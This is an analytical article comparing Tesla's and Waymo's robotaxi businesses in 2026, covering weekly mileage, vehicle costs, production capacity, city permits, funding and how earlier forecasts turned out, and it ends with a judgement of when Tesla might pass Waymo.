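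Longer operating hours also increased Tesla's mileage. According to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026), Tesla updated its public mileage counter in early December to reflect a larger fleet and longer hours. The report gives the new daily average of 230,400 miles alongside that update, so the figure probably comes from Tesla's counter. Extending service from 12 hours a day to 18 increases a fleet's mileage by half, but the length of the day limits further gains.

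Tesla could also overtake Waymo in miles driven before it does so in rides. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that the share of Waymo's California miles with a passenger on board rose from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, then fell to 52% in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla's service is younger and has been adding cars much faster, so it may well be driving a larger share of its miles empty.

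Rare faults are harder to allow for. Suppose Tesla's software has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10 million miles on average. There is a 37% chance that it hadn't appeared by the time Tesla reached 10 million miles. At 1.6 million miles a week, it would appear about every six weeks, and at 7 million, about every ten days. Every car would have the same fault, so a regulator would have reason to restrict the whole fleet.

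Cruise, Apollo Go and Waymo have all had to stop or restrict service after serious failures. Tesla hasn't yet, but it has driven only about 10 million driverless miles.

### Cars and what they cost

Waymo's newest robotaxi is the Ojai, a boxy van. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the bodies in Ningbo and ships them to Arizona as stripped shells to limit the tariff, according to Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs about $125,000, and Waymo has good reason to lower that cost. It has designed its own computer chip, which is in production for the latest cars, according to Vimal (2026), in *Waymo develops custom chip for latest robotaxi generation*.

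Tesla began inviting some customers in November to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to 每日经济新闻. This is a price and not a cost, and Tesla could be selling below cost to win customers. Still, it gives a rough idea of the gap. If a robotaxi drives 160 miles a day for five years, it covers about 292,000 miles:

- **Ojai:** $125,000 ÷ 292,000 ≈ 43 cents a mile, or $3.40 a ride at 8 miles of driving per ride.
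- **Cybercab:** $29,990 ÷ 292,000 ≈ 10 cents a mile, or about 80 cents a ride.

A difference of $2.60 a ride would hurt Waymo badly in a price war, but it wouldn't stop Waymo from undercutting human taxis, because a driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides in that time costs $10 a ride. The comparison assumes that both cars last equally long and need the same cleaning, charging and remote help, which nobody outside the companies can check. The Cybercab also has only two seats, so a family of four needs two of them or a Model Y.

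### Production

Waymo's fleet has been growing slowly relative to the company's ambitions. Its recall notices imply that it added fewer than 30 cars a week between June and November. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* attributes these targets to a report by the news site Semafor, which cites people familiar with the plans. Reaching 8,000 would have taken almost 600 new cars a week from the November recall to the end of the year. The 2027 goal is less far-fetched but requires about 270 a week, roughly ten times the recent pace.

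The extra cars are supposed to come from Hyundai, whose chief executive, José Muñoz, said in September that it would build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo in Georgia. Popa reports that the first ones not meant purely for testing were due in the last quarter of 2026. They come with redundant steering and braking, so Waymo has less to modify. But Waymo's sensors and computers are installed at a plant in Arizona, and the Ojai also passes through Waymo's plant in Mesa. If both vehicles use the same plant, its capacity could limit Waymo's growth however many cars Hyundai builds.

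Tesla has almost the opposite problem. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, said Cybercab production is "currently outpacing our deployments" (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production*). Tesla doesn't run the line every day, and unused cars are accumulating. The Cybercab needs only a fifth to a tenth as many final-assembly stations as a Model Y.

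Even a shortage of Cybercabs wouldn't delay Tesla for long, since it also uses Model Ys as robotaxis. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* lists capacity for more than 2.1 million Model 3s and Model Ys a year. At that rate, its factories could build as many cars as Waymo's entire fleet in less than a day. Tesla told shareholders in its second-quarter letter that battery packs were the main limit on producing more vehicles, but a few thousand robotaxis need only a tiny fraction of those packs.

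### Cities and permits

To deploy its cars, Tesla still needs approvals, depots, chargers, cleaners and remote staff in each city, and enough confidence in its software to run it there unsupervised.

Waymo and Tesla have expanded to new cities at a similar rate in 2026. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 by the end of October. In Texas and Florida, Tesla went from one city, Austin, at the start of the year to eight by its shareholder meeting on December 3, according to 每日经济新闻. Musk said at the meeting that Cybercabs would go to Las Vegas and Arizona next.

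Kothari points out that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida because those states impose fewer restrictions. As of February, Tesla had not applied for the permits it needs in California, which accounts for about 55% of Waymo's published miles. The applications and reviews would take Tesla much longer than the required test driving.

Tesla could therefore pass Waymo outside California well before it does nationally. If California's share has held, Waymo drives between 2.1 and 2.7 million miles a week elsewhere, and Tesla was already at 1.6 million.

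Neither company can grow quickly in Europe. Popa reports that the only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars is capped at 1,500 vehicles a year for each type, and national approvals apply only in the country that issues them. Waymo is aiming for late 2027 in Munich, under a German law, and hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. These lead times protect a company that applied early, but they also mean that foreign cities will add little to Waymo's mileage before 2028.

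### Money

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*. The investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round, and Alphabet remained the majority owner. In September Waymo arranged $5 billion of debt, Stumpf reports.

Waymo has plenty of money for cars. Expanding its fleet from 4,488 to 20,000 would cost about $1.9 billion at Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai, an eighth of the February round. Tesla had more than $41 billion in cash and investments at the end of September 2025, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, though it also has to pay for humanoid robots and chip factories. Money doesn't explain the current size of either fleet, but it could become decisive if one company cut fares below cost for years. Waymo would then depend on how patient Alphabet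 and its other investors are.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Both companies' plans imply very fast growth in 2027, so it matters how well they met their earlier plans. The October 2025 forecasts about safety drivers and metropolitan areas come from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, and the forecast about Cybercab production comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Forecast | Made | Result |
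| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla: robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area only |
| Tesla: no safety drivers in parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | First public rides on January 22, 2026 |
| Tesla: 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | Two by then; eight cities in Texas and Florida by December 2026 |
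| Tesla: Cybercab production in the second quarter of 2026 | October 2025 | Met |
| Tesla: approval of supervised FSD in Europe and China in February 2026 | January 2026 | EU-wide and Chinese approval still pending on December 3 |
| Waymo: more than 20 additional cities in 2026 | February 2026 | Nine by the end of October |
| Waymo: 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | – | "Over half a million" in November |

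Waymo's promise about cities was vaguer than it looks. The company wrote of "laying the groundwork" in them, and testing in London and Tokyo arguably counts as that. Its ride target was more specific, so the wording can't excuse a shortfall.

Musk's forecasts used to be much worse. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Seven years later, Tesla has about 1,300. It missed the Austin deadline by only three weeks, although employees still followed the first cars. Tesla's forecasts about what it would build have also been more reliable than its forecasts about where regulators and its own safety staff would let its cars drive.

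Other companies have also missed their targets. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in ride-hailing service by 2021, but Argo AI, the developer it backed, closed in 2022. General Motors missed its plan to launch Cruise's robotaxi service in 2019. Waymo has fallen short too. In March 2018, it and Jaguar announced plans for up to 20,000 electric I-Paces within two years, enough for a million trips a day. Waymo now reportedly hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

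So either company's plan for next year is weak evidence of what it will do. Their recent records are a better starting point, and Tesla's looks stronger. Tesla met the production date, removed the monitors and nearly tripled its driving in six weeks, while Waymo was adding fewer than 30 cars a week.

### The case for Tesla catching up

Tesla's best argument is that it has already done the hard part, which was getting cars to drive without a person watching. For years sceptics could answer its claims about cheap cars and huge factories by pointing out that none of its cars did this. Now more than a thousand do, and Tesla can add hundreds more at a time without waiting for a supplier. Even if its driverless fleet doubled every quarter instead of every four weeks, it would still pass Waymo's in August.

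Teslas owned by customers could also become driverless in numbers that robotaxi fleets can't match. Tesla has 1.7 million paying FSD customers worldwide, according to 每日经济新闻, and it has promised them unsupervised driving in 2027. If that worked in 1% of their cars, it would add 17,000 driverless vehicles, nearly four times Waymo's fleet, and their owners would have paid for them.

The second argument deserves much less weight because it depends on one of Musk's predicted dates and would require Tesla to trust the software in places where it has no staff nearby. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk said at the December meeting that employees still move stuck Cybercabs remotely and that the software to let owners do it isn't finished. He expected to sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month.

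### The case for Waymo staying ahead

Jared Middleman, a partner at Dragoneer, said when his firm invested in February that "we believe that lead will endure." Dragoneer has a financial interest in that view, but there is a serious argument for it. Waymo and Tesla can both easily get cars and money. Permission to run thousands of driverless cars in difficult cities is scarce, and keeping it requires a long record of few injuries. Waymo has that record over 271 million miles. At its present pace, Tesla will need years to build one as long, and a single terrible crash could halt its fleet in the meantime.

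Tesla's surplus of Cybercabs fits this argument. If the software were ready everywhere and cities were easy to open, those cars would be carrying passengers. Waymo will soon have Hyundai's cars as well as the Ojai. If it reached 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, it would be driving about 22 million miles a week, and Tesla would need roughly 18,000 robotaxis to match that mileage.

Waymo's recent performance weakens the case that its lead will last. Its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to prevent this, even though its experience was supposed to protect it from problems that stop a fleet. Its fleet plan also requires it to add cars ten times as fast as it does now, and it is about to miss its 2026 targets.

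Tesla is more likely than not to pass Waymo in weekly driverless miles at some point in 2027, unless a serious failure stops its growth. Waymo's lead in total miles is much safer. By early December, Waymo had probably driven about 380 million miles, against Tesla's 10 million. Even if Tesla were driving 14 million miles a week and Waymo only 7 million, Tesla would need about another year to close that gap.
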